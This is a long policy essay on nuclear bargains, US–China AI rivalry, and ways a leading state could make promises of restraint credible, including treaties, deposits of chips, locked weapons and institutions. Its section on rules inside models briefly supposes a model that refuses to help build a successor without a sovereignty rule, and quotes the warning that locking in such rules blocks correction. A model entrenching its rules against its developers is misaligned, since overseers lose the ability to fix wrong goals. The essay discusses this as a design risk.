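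Ukraine bargained for three years. In return for the warheads it got fuel for its nuclear power stations, American money for dismantling the missiles, and the Budapest Memorandum, which it signed with Russia, the United States and Britain on December 5, 1994. The three powers promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders, not to use force or economic pressure against it, and to go to the Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons. Ukrainian diplomats had wanted guarantees, but the Americans insisted on the English word "assurances" because a guarantee would have implied sending troops. The last warheads left for Russia in 1996.

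Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. The United States and Britain did not break the letter of the Budapest Memorandum, since they had never promised to fight, and their later weapons deliveries went beyond its terms. But Russia, the state Ukraine most feared, broke the memorandum and held a veto in the UN Security Council, where Ukraine was supposed to appeal. Baruch had complained about the veto decades earlier, and the problem had real consequences for Ukraine.

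No one can know whether a nuclear Ukraine would have deterred Vladimir Putin. Ukraine might have had a working deterrent by 2014, or it might have faced sanctions, a Russian attack in the 1990s, or both. Even so, its experience, the fate of Libya's leader and the American exit from the Iran deal give any state considering disarmament recent reasons to want more than a signed agreement.

### What predicts acceptance

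Nearly every state in these cases faced an adversary that had nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally. Such a threat may be necessary for a state to want the bomb, but it does not explain why some states refused second-class status and others accepted it.

| State | Nuclear-armed adversary | Protector | Dependence on the United States | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | United States | None | Low | Refused in 1946 |
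| France | Soviet Union | United States, distrusted | Moderate | Refused; joined the NPT in 1992 as a nuclear power |
| China | United States | Soviet Union until about 1960 | None | Refused; joined in 1992 as a nuclear power |
| India | China | None | Moderate | Refused |
| Pakistan | India | United States, distrusted | High at times | Refused |
| North Korea | United States | Soviet Union until about 1990, then only China | None | Joined, cheated and left |
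| West Germany | Soviet Union | United States, with troops | High | Accepted |
| Japan | Soviet Union, China | United States, with troops | High | Accepted, keeping the means to build |
| South Korea | China and Soviet Union, behind the North | United States, with troops | High | Accepted under pressure |
| Sweden | Soviet Union | None, but hoped for American help | Moderate | Accepted |
| Ukraine | Russia | None | High | Accepted for assurances |

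Statistical studies support this. Bleek and Eric Lorber found that, from 1945 to 2000, states with a security guarantee from a nuclear power were less likely to explore, pursue or acquire the bomb. Nicholas Miller found in 2014 that American sanctions have rarely stopped a nuclear programme already under way but have worked better as a threat. Since the late 1970s, when Congress made sanctions nearly automatic, states that depend on American trade and protection have mostly not started programmes. The states that did start them were isolated governments with little to lose, which is why sanctions seem to fail so often.

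These findings rest on few cases, since only 17 states ever set up a nuclear weapons programme. The United States also chooses whom to protect, and it may give guarantees to states that would have stayed non-nuclear anyway. But the cases of Germany and South Korea suggest that protection does make a difference, because both states showed interest in the bomb when they doubted American protection and gave it up when Washington threatened to withdraw the protection that remained.

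Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro explain the pattern by asking which states both want a bomb and can survive long enough to build one. A weak state without an ally may want one badly, but its enemies can attack before it succeeds. A state with a reliable protector has little need for one. That leaves states strong enough to deter an early attack and states only partly protected by an ally. China in 1964 belongs roughly to the first group and France to the second. In Bleek's figures, 31 countries explored a bomb, but 14 never set up a programme and another seven set one up without finishing it. Most of these 21 were too weak, too dependent or too well protected to go on.

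The effect of status is hard to measure, and no large study has isolated it. West Germany complained about inequality as bitterly as India did, but it still signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while India refused. Grievances about rank seem to have led governments to refuse mainly when they also had the strength to act on them.

### What carries over to AI

The research suggests that a state leading in AI would struggle to persuade China to give up frontier AI. China has no American security guarantee to lose, and Washington can't credibly offer one because the United States is the state China would most need protection from. China depends less on American trade than it did ten years ago, and it has nuclear weapons to deter an attack while it continues its AI programme. In Debs and Monteiro's terms, China is a strong state without a protector, the kind most likely to refuse and succeed.

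A nuclear arsenal also gives China a reason to care less about second place in AI. De Gaulle was content with a small nuclear force because the ability to destroy a few cities was enough, and more weapons would have added little. As long as better AI does not defeat China's deterrent, China can lose the AI race and still be safe from invasion. But Zaidi and Dafoe note that AI has no obvious point beyond which more capability adds little. A country with a tenth of the leader's computing power may have no AI equivalent of the French force, so it would have to rely on its nuclear weapons and hope that they continued to work.

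An AI bargain would also offer less on the civilian side. A state that signed the NPT gave up bombs and kept its power stations. That division was harder to apply to India's peaceful nuclear explosions, since a device for digging canals is also a bomb, and Husain admitted privately that the distinction between the two made no scientific sense. AI has no equivalent of weapons-grade material, so nearly all of it has both civilian and military uses, as that device did, and a ban strict enough to be safe would deprive a country of much of its future growth. If China followed Japan in keeping the means to build the weapon but not the weapon itself, it would still have the chips, engineers and data centres to build a frontier model within months.

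Washington and Beijing could instead write the rules together, as Washington and Moscow did in 1968, and ask everyone else to stay below an agreed level. China would then be among the favoured states, as it is in the NPT. The hard cases would be India, France, the Gulf states and others with their own ambitions, and some of them would make the arguments that India made. Much would depend on the cut-off date. If the United States reached some capability in January and China reached it in September, China would be a second-class state under a June cut-off but not under a December one. A future date would also start a race to meet it. The NPT avoided such a race because its cut-off date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature.

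Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies make any such deal harder to enforce than it was in 1968, when governments controlled almost all nuclear technology. But they also note that the great powers now know much more about each other than Truman and Stalin did. Stalin's fear of foreign inspectors may still be the best guide to how Beijing would react to American ones. A map of China's data centres could be used to plan sabotage as well as to check compliance.

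Resentment of second-class status probably carries over from nuclear bargains to AI with the least change. Xi's complaints about technological monopolies and exclusive blocs are close to what Beijing said about the test ban in 1963. A leading state can soften such resentment without giving up much by accepting some of the rules it wants for others. In December 1967, when West German and Japanese officials complained that only they would have to admit inspectors, Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear plants to the same inspections. The offer excluded military sites, but it satisfied Bonn and Tokyo, which relied on American nuclear weapons for their defence. China would have no such reason to accept an exemption for American military AI.

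## Promising not to use the advantage against rivals

China would have to concede much less under a promise of restraint than under a nonproliferation deal. It could keep its frontier AI programme and its claim to equal status, and Washington would want only that China not attack while the United States pulled ahead.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) look at how the United States could get its rivals to believe such a promise. The promise would rule out "trampling", their term for using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's existence. This is a narrow promise, since the United States could still impose sanctions, compete for markets, defend Taiwan, and continue building the AI that would make trampling possible.

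Two problems make this promise harder to believe than most. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that future gains may dwarf any penalty the leading state accepts today. A fine of $1 trillion is about 3 percent of what the American economy now produces in a year. If AI made the economy ten times larger, the same fine would be 0.3 percent, and dominating rivals might be worth far more than the fine. The second, the type shift problem, is that a government's intentions may change once it has the power. No American official has ever held power of this kind, so even a long record of moderation is weak evidence of how one would use it.

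### A game of pledges and attacks

Patell and Guest explore these problems by adapting a model James Fearon published in 1997, in which a state wants to show it will fight. In their version, a leader wants to show it will hold back. A restrained leader would gain nothing from dominating its rival, while an aggressive one would gain V. Only the leader knows which kind it is. The leader makes a pledge and attaches a cost of m to it. The rival then either attacks or waits. If it attacks, each side loses c and the game ends. If it waits, the leader acquires a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it.

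The outcome depends on when the leader incurs the cost m. The table gives an aggressive leader's payoffs for four kinds of cost. V is zero for a restrained leader.

| Kind of cost | If the rival attacks | If the leader dominates the rival | If the leader keeps its word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands: the leader pays only if it breaks its word | −c | V − m | 0 |
| Sunk cost: it pays now, whatever it does later | −c − m | V − m | −m |
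| Installment cost: it pays later, whatever it does | −c | V − m | −m |
| Reducible cost: it pays now and good conduct earns a refund | −c − m | V − m | 0 |

Once it has the advantage, an aggressive leader compares the payoffs in the last two columns. If it has made the pledge, it gets V − m by dominating and 0 by keeping its word, so the pledge restrains it only if the penalty, m, is at least V. If domination is worth 80, for example, the leader would gain 30 by breaking its word when the penalty is 50, but lose 10 when it is 90. Both kinds of leader make the same pledge, so the rival can't tell which it faces, but it doesn't need to know if the penalty is large enough to make both keep their word.

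Spending has no such effect if the leader loses the same amount however it later behaves. Suppose Washington spends 20 on a joint medical programme with China to prove its goodwill. An aggressive leader would then get 80 − 20 = 60 by dominating and −20 by holding back, so it would still get 80 more by dominating.

Rivals also can't infer the leader's intentions from its willingness to spend the money. If war would cost it 30, a restrained leader would spend up to 30 to avoid one. An aggressive leader would spend up to 110, because it would get both peace now and domination later. Any sum large enough to deter the aggressive leader would therefore deter the restrained one too. Most costly signals work because an insincere state is less willing to pay for them than a sincere one, but here it is more willing.

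A refundable deposit has the same threshold as a penalty, since the leader again chooses between V − m and 0, but it is easier to enforce because somebody else already holds the money or the machines. A penalty usually depends on other people to impose it. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gains by it, and foreign governments would have little hold over a country that could dominate them. Patell and Guest think the United States would still suffer some damage to its reputation, because it would have given up the chance to be admired in order to be feared, but they doubt that this would be enough to deter it.

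In one case the pledge does reveal the leader's intentions, because an aggressive leader refuses to make it and goes to war instead. Suppose such a leader expects to lose 40 if it leaves its advantage unused, because the rival would later catch up and threaten it. If the penalty for breaking the pledge is above 110, this leader would rather lose 30 by fighting at once than make the pledge.

Patell and Guest also consider the possibility that a restrained leader turns aggressive before it gets the advantage. If the rival would lose 100 by being dominated and 30 by attacking, it will wait as long as it puts the chance of that change at no more than 30 percent. The change matters only when the penalty is too small to restrain an aggressive leader. But the leader has to set the penalty before anyone knows who will be in office. A penalty of 90 would restrain a successor who valued domination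 at 80, but not one who valued it at 200.

### How much a rival's doubts help

Both players in the game know that the leader will get a decisive advantage. Chinese officials can't know this about the United States, and Patell and Guest think this uncertainty makes restraint much easier to demonstrate. Suppose, as before, that China loses 30 by attacking and 100 by being dominated, so it tolerates a risk of domination of up to 30 percent. Suppose also that China sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 percent chance that the United States gets it if it is possible, and a 50 percent chance that the United States then uses it against China. The risk is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 15 percent, so China waits, even though it thinks the United States is as likely as not to abuse the advantage.

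Suppose a breakthrough convinces Beijing that a decisive advantage is possible and raises its estimate of American success to 80 percent. The risk becomes 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent, and China attacks. To prevent that, Washington would have to bring the last figure down from 50 to 37.5 percent. It would not need China's complete trust, so measures that look weak on their own may still be worth taking. Patell and Guest accept that their measures would probably not be enough if Beijing were sure that the United States would get the advantage and wanted to use it.

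The example also assumes that an attack removes the danger. If an attack did so only half the time, China would lose 30 plus half the original risk by attacking, so it would tolerate a risk of up to 60 percent rather than attack. If China expected to catch up within a few years, the promise would have to last only until then.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give reasons to put the first two figures low. They argue that a decisive advantage may require a very large gap, whereas people who favour racing tend to imagine a level of AI that would defeat even a rival one level behind. They also argue that a rival able to steal the leader's models can keep the gap small. Washington has many good reasons to want better protection against theft, but it would make a decisive advantage more likely and so increase the need to reassure rivals.

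Beijing's estimates could also be badly wrong. AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and Rendall and colleagues expect governments to reach different conclusions about how it affects the balance of power. They add that a state might enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces, and that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make it quick to shoot. A single demonstration could raise China's estimate from 15 percent to 40 percent in a week. The United States could not pass a law in that time, let alone build a new kind of weapon, so most of the measures would have to be in place beforehand.

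### Nuclear promises and diplomacy

Some states have made a similar promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Talmadge, Michelini and Narang (2024), in *When Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, studied how adversaries reacted when the Soviet Union, China and India made it. Adversaries believed the promise only if relations were already fairly good or if the state making it had forces that were incapable of striking first.

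The Soviet case fits both of Patell and Guest's problems. Moscow pledged in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, when relations were bad and it had thousands of weapons it could have used that way. NATO governments dismissed the pledge, and records found in East Germany after 1990 showed that the Warsaw Pact had kept practising early nuclear strikes. Russia dropped the pledge in 1993, under a government that had not made it. American officers are just as sceptical of the pledge China made in 1964, although Washington would be asking Beijing to accept the same kind of promise about AI. Admiral Charles Richard, then the commander of American nuclear forces, told senators in 2020 that he could drive a truck through China's pledge.

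This evidence suggests that a bare promise about AI would help least when China was most afraid. Measures that leave the United States unable to attack should work better than measures that express good intentions. But the study covers only three countries, and a promise can be partly believed. A pledge that changed China's estimate by ten points would not be credible by most standards, but in the example it could be nearly enough to prevent a war.

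Diplomacy has uses besides making promises. Patell and Guest suggest officials can draw attention to things both countries would gain, such as cures for diseases, and work out the terms of stronger measures. Regular contact also gives China newer evidence about American intentions as people and policies change. It also lets the United States find out whether China believes its assurances. Otherwise, it might learn that China doesn't only when China attacks. The AI dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to in 2026 could serve these purposes.

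### Rules inside models and chips

Washington could also try to build the promise into AI systems. Developers write model specifications, documents that set out how an AI system should behave, and train their systems to follow them. A specification could include respect for other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already endorsed in the United Nations Charter and the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué with China. If a general asked such a system to plan the destruction of China's early-warning radars, it would refuse.

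Private companies own the American models, so the government would have to persuade or require them to add the rule. China might not care much about the distinction between the companies and the government. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers' reactions to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. The writers repeatedly treated the company's abilities as part of American state power.

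A sovereignty rule would reassure China completely only if the United States could not evade it, and at present it easily could. Users still find ways to make models do things their developers have forbidden. Anyone with a copy of a model's files can also remove its refusals with a little more training, and the American government could get a copy. Chinese inspectors would have to confirm that the models they knew about followed the rule and that there were no others. To rule out a secret model, they might need to track computing power throughout the United States.

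The rule would also have to cover a lot of ordinary research. A system that refused to design weapons might still invent a better sensor, which engineers could use to find Chinese submarines. A rule broad enough to prevent this would block much useful science.

Another difficulty is that an obedient model could help build a successor without the rule, unless it also refused to do such work. Patell and Guest warn that such a refusal could be dangerous. Developers need to be able to change a system's goals if they turn out to be wrong, and a method for making rules permanent would work as well for bad rules as for good ones.

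The government could adopt a weaker version now by requiring a public process for changing the specification, limiting who may use models without the rule, and having auditors record each exception. These steps would not stop a determined president, but they would cause delay and let more people see what was happening. The Pentagon would have to give up its demand that AI contracts allow "any lawful use", since a model with this rule could refuse lawful orders.

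Rule-enforcing chips like those Aarne and Petrie describe could make some limits harder to remove. China could inspect the hardware, which it cannot do with a promise about software. But the chips may take several years to develop, and they would not solve the problem of research with both peaceful and military uses. A chip might be able to confirm which model is running on it, but using it to determine whether a question about underwater acoustics came from a marine biologist or a submarine hunter would be much harder.

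### Congress and the use of force

Limiting the president's freedom to use force is a more familiar reform. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who sends forces into hostilities without authorisation must report to Congress within 48 hours and stop within 60 days unless Congress approves. Barack Obama's lawyers argued that the bombing of Libya in 2011 did not amount to "hostilities" under the law. Trump's lawyers said in 2018 that air strikes on Syria were not war in the constitutional sense, and his administration took a similar view of the strikes on Iran in 2025. An AI-enabled attack might also be over before the 48-hour report was due.

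Congress could require the president to consult it, or get its approval, before any first strike. Much would depend on the wording. A 2014 bill, for example, would have applied only to combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was likely to last, more than a week. A president could argue that an afternoon's attack by drones and software met neither condition.

Covert action would be an even easier way around Congress. The president normally has to tell the intelligence committees before a covert operation begins. In extraordinary circumstances he can limit this notice to eight senior members, and can keep renewing that limit every 180 days. He can also skip advance notice if he informs the committees "in a timely fashion", a phrase that Congress and the White House have interpreted differently for decades. Patell and Guest suggest replacing that phrase with a fixed deadline,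 ending the renewals, and notifying more committees when an operation might amount to the use of force.

They would make similar changes to special access programmes, the Pentagon's arrangements for its most secret technology. The defence secretary can limit reporting on some of these programmes to a handful of people in Congress. Congress could forbid such limits for weapons designed with AI, and the Pentagon could declare that it would use those weapons only in response to aggression. The defence act for 2026 also orders the Pentagon to create a committee on the future of AI, which could adopt the same principle. But new rules for AI weapons might persuade Beijing that the weapons were close, and so increase the fear the rules were meant to reduce.

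Patell and Guest value congressional oversight mainly because defying Congress would hurt a president politically at home. But Congress may object less than they expect. Many of its members are at least as hostile to China as the president is, and some might urge an attack. The loss of secrecy seems more important, because a president who had to consult dozens of legislators before a disarming strike would risk a leak that led China to send its submarines to sea.

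### Chips held abroad, locked weapons and automatic penalties

The stronger measures depend mostly on technology that doesn't exist yet, and Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept them today. The closest to practical is a deposit with a third party. Washington could place assets in another country and lose them if it broke its promise.

The leader must get an ordinary deposit back at some point, and could attack the next day. Patell and Guest propose using AI chips as the deposit instead. The United States could keep a large share of its chips in a country it did not control and run its models on them over the internet. It would never need the chips back, and the host could seize or destroy them after an American attack. Alternatively, the United States could recover its deposit a fixed number of years after reaching some level of AI, which would give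 its rivals time to negotiate or catch up.

Chips would also hold their value better than money, because losing them would hurt more as the American economy came to depend on AI. The United States would have to keep replacing old chips with new ones, though. The deposit would still have to be worth at least V, and a leader that had already dominated its rivals could take their factories and make more chips. It could also try to recapture the deposited chips, but it would have to attack the host and the rival at the same moment, because the host could destroy the chips on the first news of an attack.

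Choosing the host would be hard. Beijing would not trust a country that depended on American protection, and Washington would not leave much of its computing power in a country where China could pressure the government. Any host would gain leverage over the United States that it could use in unrelated disputes. The host would also have to decide, probably within minutes, whether the United States had really struck first.

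Weapons that can only respond to attack would avoid the problem of setting a price. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed these "active shields" in the 1980s. Such a weapon would stay locked until it detected signs of an enemy attack. Existing locks on nuclear weapons keep individuals from firing them without authorisation but do not constrain the state that owns them.

China would have to be sure that the locks worked and that the United States could not remove them and was not building unlocked weapons elsewhere. Locked weapons would also have to make up a large part of the American arsenal, or the United States could attack with the rest. Both governments would have reasons to deceive the weapons' sensors. The United States could fake a Chinese attack to unlock the weapons, and China could hide a real attack to keep them locked. Each might argue for technical standards that it secretly knew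 how to cheat.

A lock based on a weapon's location would be simpler than one based on who attacked whom. Patell and Guest give the example of a Minuteman III missile that disables itself when it enters an adversary's airspace. That missile would also be useless for retaliation, so the limit would suit interceptors and short-range drones better than the nuclear deterrent. It would not stop cyberattacks, which don't cross airspace. Even imperfect locks would give China much less reason to attack early if they made an American first strike likely to fail while leaving American defences likely to succeed.

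The last proposal is an automatic penalty. If sensors detected an American first strike, a switch might cut the power to important military data centres or lock certain weapons for a year. This reverses the logic of an active shield. The danger is that a rival could fake the evidence to switch off the American systems and then attack, and it would gain more by doing so if the penalty were heavier.

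Patell and Guest find a partial precedent in the nuclear agreement with Iran. If any party reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief, but not the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this rule in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later over the objections of Russia and China, which then refused to recognise them. The legal step was automatic, but governments still had to enforce the sanctions, and they were doing so against a much weaker country.

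China may already have a crude version of the switch. In 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to critical infrastructure in the United States. Washington regards this as a threat and is trying to remove them. But by Patell and Guest's reasoning, a promise is easier to believe if the rival can damage something when it is broken. The same is true of the deposit of chips, and this helps explain why American leaders would dislike both. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might one day help states make binding commitments, perhaps by making verification easier, but the leader would get that help at about the same time as the power to ignore its commitments.

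### Resilience instead of promises

Promises play a smaller part in two RAND proposals from 2026. One is Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium". Besides the mutual promise not to attack AI programmes, he wants Washington to use new AI capabilities carefully, so that it does not seem to want to subjugate others. He doubts that such promises could do much alone, because the two governments trust each other so little, but he sees them as a start on which officials could build practical cooperation against dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

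Most of his plan is about resilience. He wants the United States to disperse and conceal parts of its AI infrastructure, improve cybersecurity, and prepare society to keep functioning during disruption. He can ask for weaker promises than Patell and Guest do because he doesn't expect a moment when one state could dominate all the others. He thinks superintelligence will arrive through "a thousand incremental steps", sooner in some fields than in others, and that scientists and factories will need years to turn its discoveries into power.

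The plan depends more on that forecast than on any of its measures. Rendall and colleagues think the central role of AI coding agents in building AI may already be the start of a feedback loop, in which case a lead could grow too fast for the plan to work. Mazarr speaks of the two sides staying even, but he asks the United States only to avoid falling decisively behind, a condition it would also meet if it had an enormous lead. China would then have to rely on the part of the plan that Mazarr considers weakest.

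Frelinger and Mueller don't assume one path to AGI. Their "rideout" strategy aims to keep the United States out of disaster and leave its leaders as many choices as possible afterwards. They drew inspiration from the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Resilience has a great advantage over a pledge because a government can pursue it alone, without needing its rival to believe anything.

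However, resilience protects the state that has it. If American data centres became very hard to sabotage, China would have less to gain from attacking them and would tolerate a higher risk of being dominated before it attacked. This would make war less likely without making China safer. China would also lose one of its few ways of responding to a broken promise. The strategy would reassure both sides only if China became resilient too, and American chip controls make that harder.

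Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen use "restraint" in another sense in *AI and Grand Strategy*, which they wrote in January 2026 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They mean a foreign policy with fewer military commitments and more attention to trade, diplomacy and investment at home. On this view, nuclear weapons keep the United States secure, and Chinese progress in AI matters only if it threatens American territory. They say China's pursuit of AI dominance "is not an existential threat". They would therefore ease punitive trade measures, let Europe do more for its own defence, and use AI to run a smaller military.

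Lonergan and Jensen don't discuss what the United States should do if it could dominate China, and a policy of this kind would not bind a later president. It might still make a promise not to use the advantage more believable. Patell and Guest cite research showing that states trust assurances more when they come from a state with a reputation for restraint. Ten years of fewer interventions would help the United States build that reputation, but it has not shown such restraint recently. CSIS describes the first year of Trump's second term as marked by overseas raids and threats to seize land.

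### Whether reassurance concedes too much

Many Americans would object to making concessions to adversaries, especially to promising to give up an advantage the United States has worked hard to win. Patell and Guest reply that restraint would benefit America. A war with China would be extremely damaging even if the United States won, and the promise would make one less likely. Washington would only have to decide that keeping the option of destroying its rivals is not worth the risk of war. It made a similar choice at several points in the Cold War, when it designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning a war with the Soviet Union.

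The reply is more convincing for promises that give up little. If Washington has no plans to threaten China's survival, it loses almost nothing by declaring that it won't. But locked weapons and chips under foreign control would weaken the United States in other situations, including a war that China had started. A president would have to weigh that loss against the risk of a preventive attack, which RAND researchers put low in absolute terms. Drastic measures are much harder to justify than modest ones at that level of risk.

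China might also use the same methods to demand further concessions. If Washington showed that it could make binding commitments about AI, Beijing could demand one on arms sales to Taiwan and threaten to attack early if Washington refused. Patell and Guest recognise this and want researchers to concentrate on methods that suit reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty. Even that demand is open to dispute, because China's Communist Party tends to treat its own rule and the country's survival as the same thing. An American president might consider it harmless to help Chinese citizens get round censorship, while Beijing considered it a violation of sovereignty. Washington would do better to settle such cases while drafting the promise than to argue about them once it has the advantage.

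## Binding a strong state through institutions

Patell and Guest look mainly to new technology and new laws to make restraint believable. Strong states can also use an older method. They can found international organisations with weaker states and accept some of the rules themselves, which political scientists call self-binding. G. John Ikenberry of Princeton University gave the best-known account of it in *After Victory* (2001), a study of what the winners of major wars did with their new power.

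Ikenberry thinks a state in this position has three broad choices. It can dominate the other states, using its strength to win one dispute after another, it can abandon them, or it can try to build a lasting order that they support. Weaker states will support such an order only if they stop fearing that the victor will dominate or abandon them, so the victor has to limit its own freedom of action, which Ikenberry calls strategic restraint.

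A victorious state can gain more over time by accepting limits on its power, because that power fades. Suppose it can extract 10 units a year from other states by dominating them, but only for 10 years, after which its resentful neighbours will let it have only 2 a year. Over 40 years it gets 10 × 10 + 30 × 2 = 160. If it accepts limits that reduce its gains to 6 units a year, and the others keep cooperating after it has weakened, it gets 40 × 6 = 240. The weaker states also benefit, because they lose less while they are too weak to resist.

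Ikenberry compares the result to a constitution. He writes that constitutional orders "limit the returns to power". For example, a party that loses an election usually accepts defeat because the winners can't outlaw it or cancel the next election.

### How the binding works

The victor starts by creating rules and organisations that members find hard to leave. Deudney and Ikenberry (1999) call this co-binding in *The nature and sources of liberal international order*, and their main example is NATO, whose members plan their forces together and place their officers in shared commands. Any member has been able to leave the treaty with a year's notice since 1969. But a European member that left would have to rebuild much of its defence, and if the United States left, it would lose bases and ports it has used for decades. Leaving becomes harder as the members' armed forces come to depend on each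 other.

Weaker states also get a say in decisions. NATO acts by consensus, so a small member can delay a plan it dislikes and ask for changes. The leader still has the most influence, but it has to explain itself and bargain, which gives the smaller states less reason to ally against it.

The last part of the mechanism is an open political system in the leading state. Foreign diplomats can follow debates in Congress, lobby its members and find sympathetic officials in the Pentagon or the State Department. If a president wanted to abandon an ally, the ally would probably hear about it early and could appeal to Congress. Deudney and Ikenberry call this "penetrated hegemony", because outsiders have access to the leading state's decision-making. This openness is one reason Ikenberry expects democracies to bind themselves better than other states.

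He also expects more binding when the power gap is wide, because the leader can then offer more and weaker states have more to fear.

### 1815, 1919 and 1945

Britain came out of the Napoleonic Wars with the strongest navy and the most money. It gave back many of the colonies it had captured, including Java, though it kept the Cape of Good Hope, Ceylon and Malta. It also promised to meet regularly with Austria, Prussia and Russia, and to act with them against renewed French aggression. In return it got a Europe that no single power dominated, and almost 40 years without a war between great powers. France joined the meetings in 1818.

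The binding was loose, however. A proposal for a general security guarantee failed, mainly, Ikenberry argues, because the states involved could not make binding commitments. Russia's policy, for example, depended on Tsar Alexander I's own rather eccentric views. Britain itself gradually withdrew from the meetings in the early 1820s, when the eastern monarchies were using them to justify crushing revolutions.

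In 1919 Woodrow Wilson proposed much tighter limits. Members of his League of Nations would promise to protect each other's territory. The United States would give up some of its freedom to stay out of European wars, and in return it would gain a leading part in keeping the peace. France dropped its demand to separate the Rhineland from Germany, partly in return for American and British promises to defend France. But the US Senate rejected the peace treaty and never voted on the promise to France, and the British promise lapsed with the American one.

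Ikenberry thinks an agreement was within reach and blames its failure largely on Wilson's stubbornness and on missed opportunities. That may be right, but the Senate's power to refuse was part of the open system that Ikenberry counts as an advantage. The French could follow the American debate closely, but this did not help them because they had made their concession before the senators decided.

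The settlement after 1945 is his best example. Between 1944 and 1951 the United States led the creation of the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and NATO, and signed a security treaty with Japan. It promised to defend other countries, opened its market to them, and gave Western Europe about $13 billion in Marshall aid. It got military bases, trading partners and allies that mostly followed its lead, and it tied West Germany and Japan into an order where they no longer threatened their neighbours.

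The United States did not give up much control. Ikenberry (2005) himself says in *Power and liberal order* that the actual restraints on American policy in Europe "were minimal". The North Atlantic Treaty, for instance, requires each member to help a victim of attack by taking "such action as it deems necessary", which leaves the choice of action to Washington.

The United States bound itself even less in East Asia, where it signed separate treaties with Japan, South Korea and others instead of creating an Asian NATO. Ikenberry's two main reasons are that the region had no group of roughly equal states to bring together, and that the United States was so dominant there, and wanted so little from the region, that it didn't need to trade away its freedom of action. This qualifies his earlier claim that a wider power gap favours binding. A wide gap makes weaker states want limits on the leader,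 but the leader will accept limits only if it needs something it can't get by pressure alone.

### Whether institutions bind when it matters

In *The Problem of International Order Revisited* (2001), Randall Schweller, a realist (a scholar who explains world politics mainly by power), praised the book but doubted its central idea. He argued that an institution strong enough to bind weak states is usually a tool of the strongest state, and that an institution independent of the strongest state can't bind it. He thought Western countries stayed together after the Cold War because they shared values and did not expect the United States to attack them. In his view, their institutions resulted from this peace and did not cause it.

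Robert Jervis defended institutions in an exchange of letters, *Institutionalized Disagreement* (2002). He conceded that they can't stop a major power once its leaders decide to break the rules, but argued that they affect what those leaders want and can do by the time a decision comes. For example, NATO helped keep West Germany from building nuclear weapons, so no German chancellor can consider using them in a crisis. Lower tariffs created exporters who lobbied for more trade.

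Schweller replied that this argument is very hard to disprove, because Jervis could always say that states would have broken more rules without the institutions. Schweller suggested checking how often members break the rules as the leading state declines. If institutions change what states want, members should break the rules less often over time, despite the decline. If they break them more often, the institutions probably reflected the leading state's power.

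Events since then support Schweller's argument about the United States. Its share of the world economy has fallen since 2002, and it has broken with more and more of the order it built. But most other members have stayed, including many that the United States could no longer punish for leaving. Institutions seem to bind ordinary members better than the founder, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to use them to restrain a leading state.

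The Iraq War of 2003 was the first large test of whether institutions could bind a strong state. The United States invaded without the approval of the UN Security Council and over the objections of France and Germany. Hinnebusch concludes in *The Iraq War and International Relations* that neither a balance of power nor liberal institutions could restrain the United States. Ikenberry argued in 2005 that bypassing institutions makes a state's task harder. Without NATO behind the war, Washington had to bargain with individual countries for troops, and some of those governments faced pressure at home to withdraw them.

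In *Realism, Liberalism and the Iraq War* (2017), Ikenberry and Daniel Deudney argue that the war's architects wanted to preserve American primacy and that most supporters of a rule-based order opposed the invasion. This is a reasonable defence of liberal ideas, but it doesn't help the theory of binding, because a leading state's institutions are supposed to reassure others even when people who prefer primacy are in office.

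Trump's second term has been a harder test. In January 2026 he ordered the government to leave 66 international organisations, 31 of them part of the United Nations, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). The list includes the UN climate convention, according to JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations*. The Senate had approved that treaty in 1992, but Trump did not seek its approval to leave. The United States also left the World Health Organization that month, after giving a year's notice. BusinessDay reports that it had been paying about 18 percent of the organisation's budget. Leaving therefore saved Washington money and cost the other members a good deal.

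In a February 2026 interview with the student journalist Keith Maben, *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*, Ikenberry says that the order's collapse has become more likely and that the Trump administration is deliberately undermining it. But he calls its institutions "very hard to kill" and says that middle powers such as Canada, Japan and the larger European states can keep them going until a later president wants to return. The July 2026 essay *Can the Liberal Order Survive America's Retreat?* similarly describes fragmentation into regional orders as more likely than outright collapse.

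NATO is Ikenberry's best example of durability, because a 2023 law stops a president from leaving without the approval of Congress or two-thirds of the Senate. But he says Trump could still badly weaken the alliance without leaving it. He also admits that other countries now know a president like Trump can return, and he wants Congress to take back some of its power over tariffs and security. In effect, he has moved from institutions that restrain America abroad to the domestic legal limits that Patell and Guest discuss.

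The order of 1945 bound friends, which matters even more for an AI leader. Glaser (2019) objects that the idea of a liberal order concerns relations between members and has little to do with states outside it. The Soviet Union took part in the Bretton Woods conference that designed the International Monetary Fund, but it never joined the fund and turned down Marshall aid. It did join the United Nations, where the veto exempted both superpowers from the strongest rules. For most of the Cold War, the Soviet Union relied on its own army and nuclear weapons for protection against the United States.

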